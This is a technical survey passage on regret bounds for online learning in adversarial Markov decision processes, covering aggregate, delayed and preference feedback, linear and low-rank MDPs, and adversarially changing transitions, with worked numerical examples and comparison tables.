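Normally distributed noise could push losses outside the range from 0 to 1, so the proof makes σ small, of order 1/√(ln T), and cuts off the rare losses that still fall outside it. This halves the bound and requires T ≥ H²A. The resulting constant is tiny. With ten bandits of ten arms each and a million rounds, σ is 0.026 and the bound is about 500, while the ordinary bandit proof gives about 5,000 and also holds when the learner sees less. With these constants, the newer bound is larger only for episodes of about 100 steps or more. Cohen, Hazan and Koren expect that the logarithmic factor is unnecessary.

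### One multi-task problem in every state

To bring in the number of states, Lancewicki and Mansour send the learner to one of n states at random in the first step, whatever action it takes, and keep it there until the episode ends. Each state contains its own multi-task problem with H − 1 bandits. The learner visits each state about T/n times, and the regrets add up to

n · H²√(A · T/n) = H²√(nAT).

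They write this as H²√(SAT), because their S counts the states per step. With S = nH for all layers together, the bound is

√(H³SAT),

which is H times √(HSAT), the order of the minimax regret when the learner sees the separate losses. For S = 100, A = H = 10 and a million episodes, it is 1,000,000 instead of 100,000, ignoring constants, or 10% of the largest possible loss.

The theorem assumes only T ≥ 2n, which can't be enough, because regret is at most HT and √(H³SAT) exceeds HT until T reaches HSA, or 10,000 episodes in the example. The multi-task bound leads to the same condition, since it requires H²A visits to each of the n states.

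### Learning from totals

The lower bound is tight for known transitions. Lancewicki and Mansour reach it with policy optimization, which normally estimates a Q-value using the losses from the current step to the end of the episode. Here, the learner can't separate those losses from earlier ones, so the algorithm uses the expected loss of the whole episode, given that the policy visits state s and takes action a there. They call this the U-function. It exceeds the Q-value by the expected loss before the learner reaches s. That loss is the same for every action in s, so the performance difference lemma also holds with U in place of Q.

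Suppose that in the two-layer process with states s, x and y, action 2 at s now has loss 1 and action 1 has loss 0. Under the uniform policy, a learner that reaches x has taken action 2 at s with probability 0.15/0.55 ≈ 0.27. In a red episode, actions 1 and 2 at x have Q-values 1 and 0, and U-values 1.27 and 0.27. Action 1 at x is therefore worse than action 2 by 1 under both Q and U.

U-values, like Q-values, are at most H, and the regret is of order

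√(H³SAT) + H³√T.

The leading term is the same as in the 2021 bound of Luo and colleagues for policy optimization with separate losses. It was H times too large in that setting, but it is optimal under aggregate feedback. The second term is no larger than the leading term if SA is at least H³. The example with S = 100 and A = H = 10 just meets this condition, but doubling the number of steps, with ten states in each, would violate it.

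Ito, Jamieson and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs*, removed the condition. They use follow-the-regularized-leader over occupancy measures, with a loss estimate adapted from one that Maiti and co-authors devised for routing problems in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2025). If c is the total loss of the episode, the estimate for the pair (s,a) is

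c · ( 1[visited (s,a)] / q(s,a) − 1[visited s] / q(s) ),

where 1[·] is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. On average this equals the Q-value of the action minus the value of the state. Summed over the visits of any fixed policy, these differences give that policy's loss minus the learner's, so the learner can use them in place of the unknown losses. In the original two-layer process, a learner that takes action 1 at x and suffers a total loss of 1 records 1/0.275 − 1/0.55 = 1.82 for action 1 and −1.82 for action 2.

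If the total loss is at most 1, the mean of the squared estimate is at most 1/q(s,a), as it is for a single loss between 0 and 1 under ordinary bandit feedback. The square-root regularizer then gives regret of order √(HSAT). If the total can be as large as H, the regret is multiplied by H, for a bound of √(H³SAT) + HSA ln T, with no logarithm in the leading term.

The same algorithm adapts to easier losses. Its regret grows only as ln T if the losses come from a fixed distribution with a single best action in each state. When total losses are at most 1, a variant with a log-barrier has regret of order Σ ln T/Δ(s,a), where the sum runs over all suboptimal actions and the gap Δ(s,a) is the expected extra loss from taking action a once in state s. Ito and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same form, with the sum restricted to states that an optimal policy visits. If the gaps stay the same,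 regret in this setting grows in proportion to the number of actions rather than its square root.

### Totals and unknown transitions

A large gap remains when the transitions are unknown. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, gave the first algorithm for adversarial losses in this setting. The learner picks an occupancy measure using estimated transitions, so the measure it gets under the true transitions is slightly different. They treat this as a linear bandit problem in which an adversary distorts each choice before the learner plays it, by an amount that shrinks as the estimates improve. They prove a regret bound of order √T times an unspecified polynomial in H, S and A, and Lancewicki and Mansour work out that polynomial. The table lists the known bounds, omitting logarithms and terms that don't grow as √T. Its last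 column compares each bound with √(H³SAT) for S = 100 and A = H = 10.

| Transitions | Algorithm | Regret bound | Relative to √(H³SAT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Lancewicki and Mansour | √(H³SAT) + H³√T | 2 |
| Known | Ito and colleagues | √(H³SAT) | 1 |
| Unknown | Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues | S⁶A^(5/2) · √T/H | 3 · 10¹⁰ |
| Unknown | Lancewicki and Mansour | H²S√(AT) | 32 |
| Unknown | Ito and colleagues | H²S√(AT) + H^(3/2) · SA√T | 63 |

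For unknown transitions, Lancewicki and Mansour's upper bound is √(HS) times the lower bound. Ito and colleagues' upper bound has the same order as theirs as long as there are no more actions than steps. With more actions, its second term dominates and grows in proportion to A. The lower bound for unknown transitions and separate losses, H√(SAT), is smaller than √(H³SAT), so it doesn't narrow the gap. The algorithms that reached H√(SAT) in November 2026 work only when the losses are shown separately.

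### What a delay costs

Now suppose that the learner gets the separate losses of episode t, but only at the end of episode t + dₜ. An oblivious adversary chooses the delays dₜ along with the losses, and D is their sum. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, showed that with unknown transitions every algorithm has regret of order at least

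H√(SAT) + H√D.

The first term is the bound without delays. To get the second, let every delay equal d, so that D = dT. The adversary divides the run into T/d blocks of d episodes and keeps the losses fixed within each block. Nothing about a block reaches the learner before the block is over. Even if the learner then sees every loss, it faces a full-information problem with T/d rounds in which every round counts d times. Coin tosses force regret of order H√(T/d) in such a problem, and hence

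d · H√(T/d) = H√(dT) = H√D.

Two actions and one state per layer are enough for this argument. The regret comes from outdated information, not from a need to explore, so the bound contains neither S nor A. Larger instances would add only the logarithmic factors that appear under full information.

The delay term exceeds H√(SAT) only if D is larger than SAT, that is, if the average delay is longer than SA episodes. With S = 100 and A = H = 10, this is 1,000 episodes. If the learner knows the transitions, the first term falls to √(HSAT), and the delay term is larger once the average delay exceeds SA/H = 100 episodes.

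The adversary has to change the losses from block to block. When losses are drawn from a fixed distribution, old observations remain useful. For this case, Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour prove a bound in which delays add only about HS times the longest delay, regardless of how long the run is.

### Algorithms for late losses

A simple way to handle delays is to run d + 1 copies of an ordinary algorithm in turn, so that each copy has its feedback before it plays again. But this multiplies the regret by √(d + 1), whereas the lower bound only adds a term. When delays vary, the regret of this method also depends on the longest one. If one episode's losses arrive only at the end of the run, the longest delay can be almost T, although the total delay D increases by at most T. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour avoid this by ignoring feedback that takes longer than some limit β, since at most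 D/β episodes can have delays that long.

With known transitions and full information, a delayed version of O-REPS has regret of order H√(T + D), which matches the lower bound up to logarithms. Bandit feedback is harder because the policy may change a lot before a loss arrives. If the learner took an action when its probability was 0.1, importance weighting multiplies the loss by 10. But if the probability has since risen to 0.4, that weight makes the next update too noisy. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov (2023), in *Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP*, divide by the larger of the two probabilities, so the weight falls to 2.5. This introduces some bias but limits the noise.

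Their bound was the first for bandit feedback with a delay term that grows only as √D and contains neither S nor A, but that term, H³√D, is H² times the lower bound. The earlier *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* (2022) has the delay term H(SA)^(1/4) · √D, which is smaller unless SA exceeds H⁸, or 100 million when H = 10. *A Unified Analysis of Nonstochastic Delayed Feedback* (2023) applies follow-the-regularized-leader over occupancy measures to late losses and describes its handling of delay as optimal. In 2025, Zierahn and co-authors obtained the optimal delay term H√D for unknown transitions, plus a term proportional to the longest delay. The algorithm of Kulkarni and colleagues, which delays its own updates to remove a factor of √S, also tolerates delayed feedback.

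| Year | Algorithm | Term without delays | Delay term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour | S√A · T^(2/3) | H² · D^(2/3) |
| 2022 | *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback* | HS√(AT) | H(SA)^(1/4) · √D |
| 2023 | Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Sotnikov | H²S√(AT) | H³√D |
| 2025 | Zierahn and co-authors | HS√(AT) | H√D |
| 2026 | Kulkarni and colleagues | H^(5/2) · √(SAT) | H³√D |
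| | Lower bound | H√(SAT) | H√D |

All these bounds are for bandit feedback and unknown transitions. Only the 2026 bound has the right dependence on S, A, T and D at once, but its powers of H are still too high. None of the algorithms in the table reaches the lower bound in both terms.

### Comparisons instead of losses

Preference feedback, which shows the learner only which of two options wins, changes the power of T. An action is a pair of the K options, so A = K². The loss again depends on Borda scores, and regret is of order (H²SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) if the choice of pair doesn't affect the next state. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, allow the pair to affect it and prove that the minimax regret for known transitions is then of order

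min{ HT, (H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) },

up to logarithms.

The power ⅔ appears because making informative comparisons adds to the regret. In a bandit, a learner can keep learning about a good arm by pulling it, but here it may have to compare poor options to find out which good option has the higher score. Detecting a gap of ε takes about K/ε² informative comparisons in each of S states. In the hard instance, each comparison sends the learner to states with higher losses for the rest of the episode, which adds regret of order H. Exploring therefore adds about HSK/ε² to the regret, and failing to find the best options adds εHT. The two are equal at ε = (SK/T)^(1/3), which gives the stated rate. If a comparison adds regret for only one step, the regret from exploration is smaller by a factor of H and the final regret by a factor of H^(1/3).

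With K = H = 10, S = 100 and a million episodes, the rate is 1,000,000, compared with 464,000 when pairs don't affect transitions. It grows only as A^(1/6) in the number of actions, because one comparison of a random pair provides an estimate for every option. Tsuchiya and colleagues reach the rate by giving the learner a fixed probability of comparing a random pair in every state. Unknown transitions add a term of order HSK√T, or HS√(AT), which is negligible in long runs.

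### When the path is hidden too

In *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback*, Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan (2026) study a learner that sees only the total reward of each episode, not the states it visited. The rewards come from fixed distributions rather than an adversary and add up to at most 1 per episode, but every algorithm has regret of order at least A^(H/2) · √T on some process, even with only two states per step.

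A problem built like a combination lock gives this rate. Each step has a right state and a wrong state. One action keeps the learner in the right state, and all others move it to the wrong state for the rest of the episode. At the end, the learner receives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε in the right state and ½ in the wrong one. A learner that sees its path can find the correct actions one at a time, within 100 episodes if A = H = 10. A learner that doesn't see its path can only test whole sequences of actions. This is a bandit problem with A^H arms, one for each sequence, so the regret lower bound is of order √(A^H · T). For A = H = 10, regret grows in proportion to T until T reaches about 10¹⁰.

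The algorithm of Zhuo and colleagues has regret of roughly (nA)^H · √T, where n is the number of states per step. The √T matches the lower bound, but for n = 2 and A = H = 10 the factor in front of it is about 10¹³, compared with 10⁵ in the lower bound. Regret is much lower if the states of each step have an order and the process can never move to a higher one, for example when the state is the number of items a seller has left. The exponent then depends on n instead of H, with an upper bound of roughly (HA)ⁿ · √T and a lower bound of roughly (HA)^(n/2) · √T.

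## Large state spaces described by features

A regret of order H√(SAT) is of little use when the states are camera images or there are millions of actions. In such problems, learners describe each state and action by d numbers, called features. If d is small, an observation in one state carries information about many others, and the regret may depend on d instead of S and A. For d to replace the number of actions, the features must describe the losses as well as the transitions, and the learner must know the features in advance.

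### Linear mixture MDPs and linear MDPs

In a linear mixture MDP, the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of d known models,

P(s′|s,a) = θ₁P₁(s′|s,a) + … + θ_d P_d(s′|s,a).

The learner knows the models but not the weights, which may differ from layer to layer. The general definition also allows negative weights and models that aren't probability distributions. It restricts the losses only to the usual range from 0 to 1.

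In the two-layer process with states s, x and y, suppose that under model 1 the learner reaches x with probability 0.9 after action 1 and 0.2 after action 2. Under model 2, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6. The true probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3 then correspond to weights of 0.75 on model 1 and 0.25 on model 2, and adding more actions would not add unknowns. A learner that always takes action 1 and reaches x in 80% of its episodes can solve for the weights and predict that action 2 leads to x with probability 0.3, without having tried it.

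Linear MDPs use features of single state-action pairs. Liu, Wei and Zhou (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient and Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear MDPs*, define them by

P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a) · ψ(s′) and ℓₜ(s,a) = φ(s,a) · θₜ,

where each dot stands for the inner product of two vectors with d entries. The learner knows φ but not ψ or θₜ, and the adversary picks a new θₜ for every episode.

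For example, let actions 1, 2 and 3 at s have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.6). Action 3 must then behave like choosing action 1 with probability 0.4 and action 2 with probability 0.6. If actions 1 and 2 lead to x with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, action 3 leads to x with probability 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.3 = 0.5. If their losses in some episode are 0.2 and 0.7, its loss is 0.4 · 0.2 + 0.6 · 0.7 = 0.5.

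Any ordinary MDP is also a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair of a layer. If all layers have the same size, the feature dimension d is SA/H, and the features do not make the problem smaller.

### Twenty signs instead of a million arms

The lower bounds for both models come from the linear bandit, a bandit whose arms share a few unknown parameters. In the version that *Computationally Efficient Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2022) uses, each action a is a list of d signs, so there are 2^d actions. A pull earns a reward of 1 with probability

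1/6 + μ₁a₁ + … + μ_d a_d,

where each μᵢ is either Δ or −Δ. The best action matches all d signs, and every wrong sign lowers the expected reward by 2Δ.

The learner doesn't have to test 2^d arms separately, because every pull provides evidence about all the signs. But it provides little about each one. Flipping one sign changes the probability of a reward by 2Δ, which gives a KL divergence of about 14.4Δ² per pull. The 2022 paper sets Δ = 0.072/√T, so the divergence over the whole run is only 0.075. By Pinsker's inequality, the learner then gets each sign wrong in at least 40% of the rounds, averaged over the possible values of μ. In a long run, its regret is at least about

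0.4 · 2Δ · dT ≈ 0.058 · d√T.

For d = 20 there are about a million actions, so √A is about 1,000. But regret grows as d√T rather than √(AT), so √T is multiplied by 20 instead of about 1,000.

This bandit becomes an MDP if the reward determines whether the learner spends the rest of the episode in a good or a bad state, as in the tree instance. This multiplies the regret by about H, to dH√T. The transition probabilities are linear in the unknown numbers μᵢ, so the process is a linear mixture MDP.

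*Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) raises the bound by another factor of √H, using a separate linear bandit for every step. The learner moves along a chain of states. At each step it picks a list of d − 1 signs and jumps to the good state with a probability close to 1/H, which is slightly higher if the signs are right. Because jumps are rare, the learner has a good chance of meeting most of the H bandits in an episode, and a jump in the first half still saves it a constant fraction of the H steps. Rare events also make a difference in probability easier to detect, so the largest gap the designer can hide falls to order 1/√(HT). Up to constants, the regret is

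H bandits · d signs · H steps saved · 1/√(HT) · T episodes = dH^(3/2) · √T.

The chain has about 2H states when copied into layers. For an ordinary MDP of that size, H√(SAT) is of order H^(3/2) · √(AT), so the chain's lower bound has d in place of √A. However, the instance has 2^(d−1) actions, so it can't be built with only a few actions per state, and its lower bound need not apply in that case.

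### Features for the transitions only

Suppose now that the learner faces a linear mixture MDP with bandit feedback. Zhao, Yang and colleagues, in *Learning Adversarial Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes with Bandit Feedback*, proved in 2023 that its regret is at least of order

dH√T + √(HSAT).

The term dH√T comes from learning the transitions. The term √(HSAT) still depends on the number of actions because the losses have no structure. The hard instance with one bandit per state has uniformly random transitions. A single known model describes these transitions, so the instance is a linear mixture MDP with d = 1.

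The chain instance has fixed losses and separate weights for each step, so it also applies here and raises the dH√T term to dH^(3/2) · √T. However, √(HSAT) is often larger because the instance needs many actions. With d = 11 and S = 2H, it has 1,024 actions. Ignoring constants, the term from learning the transitions is then larger than √(HSAT) only if episodes have more than about 17 steps.

The best upper bound is

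d√(HS³T) + √(HSAT),

from Li, Zhao and Zhou (2024), in *Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback*. Its loss term is optimal. Its transition term doesn't depend on A but contains S^(3/2), which makes it S^(3/2)/H times the lower bound from the chain, or 100 times for S = 100 and H = 10.

Their algorithm estimates the weights by least squares and then applies mirror descent to occupancy measures, as UOB-REPS does. The learner reaches only one next state per step, so the errors in the observed frequencies of different states are correlated. Standard confidence bounds for regression don't allow for this correlation. Zhao and colleagues therefore used only the data on the next state with the greatest uncertainty, which gave a transition term of dS²√T. Li and colleagues use all next states, with a confidence bound that Périvier and Goyal developed for a shop choosing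 which products to display. Each customer buys at most one product, so purchases of different products are correlated in the same way. Using all next states reduces the transition term by a factor of √(S/H).

Two papers from 2026 applied policy optimization to this problem. Cheng, Zhao and Li (2026) gave the first such algorithm in *Policy Optimization for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Unknown Transitions*, but both terms of their regret bound are H times as large as those in the 2024 bound. In October 2026, Li and Tsuchiya removed this factor with their soft-minimum update. Their bound has the same order as the 2024 bound, so the gap in S remains.

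The bound for ordinary MDPs has improved since Li, Zhao and Zhou published their result. The bound available then was HS√(AT), which their result beats if d is below √(HA/S). The algorithm that Li and Tsuchiya published in November 2026 doesn't use features and has regret of order H√(SAT) in long runs. Li, Zhao and Zhou's result beats that only if d is below √(HA)/S. For S = 100 and H = 10, this requires more than 1,000d² actions, or 25,000 for d = 5.

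Better algorithms could lower that threshold, but the possible gain is small. The lower bound includes a √(HSAT) term, so features that describe only the transitions can't reduce the order of the regret by more than a factor of √H, which is 3.2 in the example.

### All losses shown

Under full information, the learner doesn't need features for the losses, because it sees them all. The algorithm POWERS, from *Near-optimal Policy Optimization Algorithms for Learning Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2021), has regret of order dH^(3/2) · √T, up to logarithms. This matches the lower bound from the chain, which also holds under full information because the chain's losses never change. For d = H = 10, the POWERS bound is 316√T, the same as H√(SAT) with 100 states and 10 actions. However, the POWERS bound doesn't depend on the number of states, and it depends on the number of actions only through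 a logarithm.

POWERS needs less information about the transitions than the algorithms for bandit feedback. A learner that knows the whole loss function can compute the value of each next state. It then estimates the weights by predicting that value, a method called value-targeted regression, without estimating the probability of each next state separately.

If all steps share the same weights, one factor of √H disappears. Ji and colleagues proved a bound for this case with small rewards. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) converts it to Hd√T + Hd² for rewards of up to 1 per step. The leading term, Hd√T, is of the same order as the lower bound from a single linear bandit per episode.

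A harder benchmark lets the comparison policy change between episodes. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial* (2024) gives matching upper and lower bounds for linear mixture MDPs under full information, of order

dH^(3/2) · √T + √(HT(H + P)),

where P measures the amount of change. If the comparison policy stays fixed, P is zero and the added term is only H√T.

### Features for transitions and losses

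In a linear MDP, the regret need not depend on the number of actions, even under bandit feedback. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) describes how to write the chain as a linear MDP, so the lower bound of order dH^(3/2) · √T holds for linear MDPs too. The bound has no term like √(HSAT), because the instance with a separate bandit in every state would need a separate feature for every state-action pair in a layer.

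An algorithm with regret of order √T has existed since 2024, but it needs exponential time, and polynomial-time algorithms reached √T only in 2026. Luo and colleagues obtained a bound of order T^(14/15) in 2021, and groups led by Dai, Sherman, Kong and Liu later lowered the exponent. Kulkarni and colleagues compiled the bounds in the table, except the one from October 2026. The last column shows roughly how many episodes it takes for each expression to fall below HT, the largest possible loss, when d = H = A = 10. The calculation leaves out constants, logarithms and terms that don't grow with T.

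| Year | Result | Order of regret | Polynomial time | Below HT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Luo and colleagues | d²H⁴ · T^(14/15) | Yes | 10⁷⁵ |
| 2023 | Dai and co-authors | d^(2/3) · H^(20/9) · A^(1/9) · T^(8/9) | Yes | 10¹⁸ |
| 2023 | Sherman and co-authors | dH² · T^(6/7) + d^(3/2) · H⁴ · T^(5/7) | Yes | 10¹⁶ |
| 2024 | Kong and co-authors | d^(7/5) · H^(12/5) · T^(4/5) | No | 10¹⁴ |
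| 2024 | Liu and co-authors | d^(3/2) · H³ · T^(3/4) | Yes | 10¹⁴ |
| 2024 | Liu and co-authors | d^(7/2) · H^(7/2) · √T | No | 10¹² |
| October 2026 | Liu, Wei and Zhou | d⁵H^(9/2) · √T | Yes | 10¹⁷ |
| November 2026 | Kulkarni and colleagues | d³H⁴ · √T | Yes | 10¹² |
| | Lower bound | dH^(3/2) · √T | | 10³ |

Kong and co-authors also assume that some policy explores all directions of the feature space. The number of actions appears in only one of these bounds, as A^(1/9).

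The algorithms with regret of order √T rely on a policy's expected loss being linear in its expected features. Averaging φ(s,a) over the state-action pairs a policy visits in each layer gives dH numbers, which replace the SA entries of an occupancy measure. The problem becomes a linear bandit in which each policy is an action, but the set of possible actions depends on the unknown transitions. The inefficient algorithm of 2024 estimates the expected features of every policy in a fine grid of exponentially many policies.

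Liu, Wei and Zhou avoid this enumeration by starting with a ball that contains all possible expected features. The bandit algorithm proposes 2dH points in the ball, and for each point the learner looks for a mixture of policies whose expected features are close to it. If the transition data rule out such a mixture, the learner cuts off the part of the ball around that point and starts again with new proposals. Otherwise it plays a policy from one of the mixtures. The computing time is polynomial in T, d, H and the number of actions A, but the regret bound does not depend on A.

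The algorithm needs only the total loss of each episode. Most of its regret bound comes from errors in the estimated features. The bandit algorithm alone contributes a term of order d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · √T. For d = H = 10, this term is 10,000√T, while the whole bound is about 3 billion √T.

Kulkarni and colleagues use policy optimization instead. The efficient algorithm of 2024 kept each policy for about √T episodes to measure how its features vary, and these slow updates led to regret of order T^(3/4). Kulkarni and colleagues take the measurements from later episodes while the policy continues to change, using a matrix version of geometric resampling with rejection. Their bound holds with high probability, whereas that of Liu, Wei and Zhou holds only in expectation. If losses arrive with a total delay of D, the bound of Kulkarni and colleagues grows by a term of order d^(3/2) · H³ · √D.

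The upper and lower bounds now grow with the same power of T, but the upper bound is still larger by a factor of d²H^(5/2), or about 32,000 in the example. When d exceeds H, the bound for the computationally efficient algorithm is smaller than the 2024 bound for the inefficient one, so computing time no longer explains the gap.

### Features the learner must discover

Low-rank MDPs have transitions of the same form, φ(s,a) · μ(s′), but the learner knows neither φ nor μ. It has only a class of candidate features that contains the right ones. This setting is closer to practice, where neural networks learn their own features, but regret again depends on the number of actions.

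When the learner doesn't know the features φ of a low-rank MDP, the factor √A is unavoidable even under full information. To see this, consider a process with d states in each layer. Let φ(s,a) be the list of the d probabilities with which action a leads from s to the next states, and let μ(s′) select the entry for s′. Every such process is low-rank with dimension d, however many actions it has. Without φ, which essentially specifies where each action leads, the learner faces an ordinary MDP with unknown transitions and S = dH states, so the lower bound H√(SAT) becomes H^(3/2) · √(dAT). Liu, Wei and colleagues (2024) cite a similar lower bound by Zhao and co-authors, H√(dAT), in *Beating Adversarial Low-Rank MDPs with Unknown Transition and Bandit Feedback* and draw the same conclusion about A.

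With bandit feedback and unstructured losses, the lower bound also depends on the number of states. Liu, Wei and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(SAT) for long runs. The instance with one bandit per state raises this to √(HSAT), and it applies here because its transitions are uniformly random and so have dimension 1. Low-rank transitions alone therefore reduce regret very little under bandit feedback.

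For their upper bounds, Liu, Wei and colleagues first explore for about T^(2/3) episodes without regard to losses. This gives a transition model with an error of order T^(−1/3), and using that model for the rest of the run adds regret of order T · T^(−1/3) = T^(2/3). Under full information, the regret is of order

H³(d² + A) · T^(2/3).

Under bandit feedback they assume that the losses are linear in the unknown features, which removes the dependence on S. The bound is then of order

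d³H³A(d² + A) · T^(2/3).

The bound grows as A² once A exceeds d². This dependence on A comes partly from the loss estimate. The probability of reaching a state is linear in the features of the previous layer, so the learner can share data between states. But it uses ordinary importance weighting for the action it takes in each state, and the weight can be as large as A when the learner explores uniformly.

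This algorithm has to consider an exponentially large set of policies. The efficient versions have regret of order T^(4/5), with unspecified powers of A, d and H.

Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025) showed in *Decision Making in Hybrid Environments* that √T regret is possible for low-rank processes with linear losses. Their general method keeps a probability for each pair of a transition model and a best policy. In each episode, it balances the expected regret against the information it expects to gain about the right pair. If the set of possible loss functions is convex, adversarial losses add essentially only the logarithm of the number of policies, compared with losses from a fixed distribution. Solving the balancing problem exactly is impractical for large classes of models.

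*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) gives a version that estimates values instead of full transition models. It handles bandit feedback when the learner knows the features of the losses. If the learner has to discover those features too, the bound grows as a power of the number of candidate features, whereas the T^(2/3) bound of 2024 grows only with the logarithm of that number.

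## When the adversary also changes the transitions

Regret grows only as the square root of the number of actions because the transitions stay fixed. If the adversary can choose a new transition function for every episode, and the learner sees only its own path, the unavoidable regret grows as A^(H/2). In this section, every layer has n states, so S = nH, and the adversary also chooses each episode's starting state.

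### A combination lock with shuffled states

In the combination lock for learners that don't see their path, a learner can make progress only by testing whole sequences of actions. An adversary that controls the transitions can impose the same limit on a learner that does see its path, by ensuring that the visited states carry no information.

The lock again has a good and a bad state in each layer and a secret sequence of H correct actions that stays the same throughout the run. But in every episode, the adversary tosses a coin for each layer to decide which state is good. The final loss is 1 with probability ½ − ε if all H actions were correct, and with probability ½ otherwise. All earlier losses are zero.

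Whatever the learner does, its next state is the result of a fair coin toss, so seeing the path doesn't help it find the right actions one at a time. Only the final loss is informative. The A^H sequences therefore act as separate arms of a bandit, and the regret is at least

(1/20) · min{√(A^H · T), T}.

The table shows the two orders of regret for H = 10, without constants. The lock has S = 20 states.

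| Actions A | Sequences A^H | Lock, T = 10⁶ | Lock, T = 10¹² | Fixed unknown transitions, H√(SAT), T = 10¹² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 32,000 | 3.2 · 10⁷ | 6.3 · 10⁷ |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1,000,000 | 10¹¹ | 1.4 · 10⁸ |

Going from two actions to ten multiplies the regret by 2.2 if the transitions are fixed, and by 3,125 in the lock once the run is long enough. With two actions, the lock is no harder than the worst fixed transitions, because the learner's choices can change the loss by at most one unit per episode.

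### Games against an unseen opponent

Tian, Wang, Yu and Sra introduced the two-action lock in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, where they proved a lower bound of order min{√(2^H · T), T}. In a Markov game, the next state and the loss depend on the actions of two players. If the learner can't see its opponent's actions, an opponent that changes its policy between episodes has the same effect as an adversary that changes the transitions and losses. An opponent with four actions per step is enough to produce the lock.

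In their version, the right action in each layer is a secret bit, which is flipped in the state labeled 1. The learner can see the label, so the flip only renames the actions. The best policy is therefore a Markov policy, like all the policies in earlier sections, which means its action depends only on the current state. The learner can't avoid the regret even if it uses everything it has seen, including earlier steps of the same episode.

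Tian and colleagues concluded that a learner in such a game needs a weaker benchmark, so they use the value of the game, the best result the learner could guarantee against a perfect opponent. Their algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3) against that benchmark for fixed S, A and H, however many actions the opponent has.

### Seeing the transitions afterwards

Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, extended the lock to any number of actions and states. They split the n states of each layer into pairs and give each pair its own lock and an equal share of the episodes. The regrets add up to

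(n/2) · √(A^H · 2T/n) = √(nA^H · T/2).

They also analyzed the case where the learner sees the whole transition function after each episode. The table gives their bounds against the best Markov policy in our notation, omitting constants and logarithms of T.

| Losses seen | Transitions seen | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | H√(ST log A) | H√(ST log A) |
| On the path | All | H√(SAT) | S√(HAT log A) |
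| All | On the path | √(nA^(H−1) · T) | H^(3/2) · √(nA^H · T log A) |
| On the path | On the path | √(nA^H · T) | H^(3/2) · √(nA^H · T log A) |

Regret is exponential in H only if the learner doesn't see the transitions it didn't take. Seeing all the losses hardly helps, because the adversary can put the signal in the last transition instead of the last loss, which shortens the lock's action sequence by only one action. If the learner also sees the transitions it didn't take, the lower bound has the same order as for fixed unknown transitions.

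For the lower bounds in the first two rows, the adversary divides the run into about S blocks. In each block, it sends the learner to one state, where a single choice determines the loss for half of the episode. A block of T/S episodes forces regret of order H√((T/S) log A) if the learner sees all losses, and H√(AT/S) under bandit feedback. The second construction needs more than A states per layer so that each action can lead to a different state.

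The upper bound in the last row treats every deterministic Markov policy as an expert. After each episode, the learner assigns the observed loss to all policies that would have taken the same actions in the states it visited, and divides it by their total probability. There are A^S policies, so the penalty term is S ln A/η. The stability term is at most ηH²A^H · T/2, since each action sequence contributes at most H² per episode. The best η gives H√(2SA^H · T ln A). (The published theorem leaves out the factor of H^(3/2) that separates this from the lower bound.)

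The algorithm has to keep a probability for each of the A^S policies. In 2013, Abbasi-Yadkori and co-authors showed that achieving sublinear regret is computationally hard when an adversary changes the transitions, even if the learner sees everything after each episode.

### Policies that remember

With fixed transitions, the best policy in hindsight can always be Markov, because only the average of the loss functions matters. If the transitions change, an early state may reveal which transition function applies in the current episode, and a policy that uses this history can do better than any Markov policy.

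Wang, Ji, Shi and Zou give an example with five episodes in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. The transitions alternate between two functions, with the first applying in three episodes and the second in two. The learner passes through a different second state under each function but then reaches the same third state, where action 0 is right under the first function and action 1 is right under the second. The best Markov policy always takes action 0 there and has an average loss of 2/5. A policy that also looks at the second state has zero loss.

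They therefore compare the learner with the best fixed history-dependent policy, which can base each action on everything that has happened so far in the episode. This class is much larger than the class of Markov policies. With two states per layer and H = 10, a deterministic Markov policy specifies 20 actions, while a deterministic history-dependent policy specifies an action for each of 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 state sequences.

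Estimating the average transition function doesn't help here, because a policy's expected loss under the average transitions can differ from its average loss under the actual ones. Wang and co-authors' algorithm, AD-FTRL, avoids estimating transitions altogether. The probability of a complete path τ is the product of two factors. One, Π(τ), multiplies the policy's action probabilities along the path, and the other, F(τ), multiplies the transition probabilities. The learner knows Π(τ), so it records

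(total loss along τ) / Π(τ)

for the path it took and 0 for all others. The average of this estimate is F(τ) times the total loss, whatever the transitions were.

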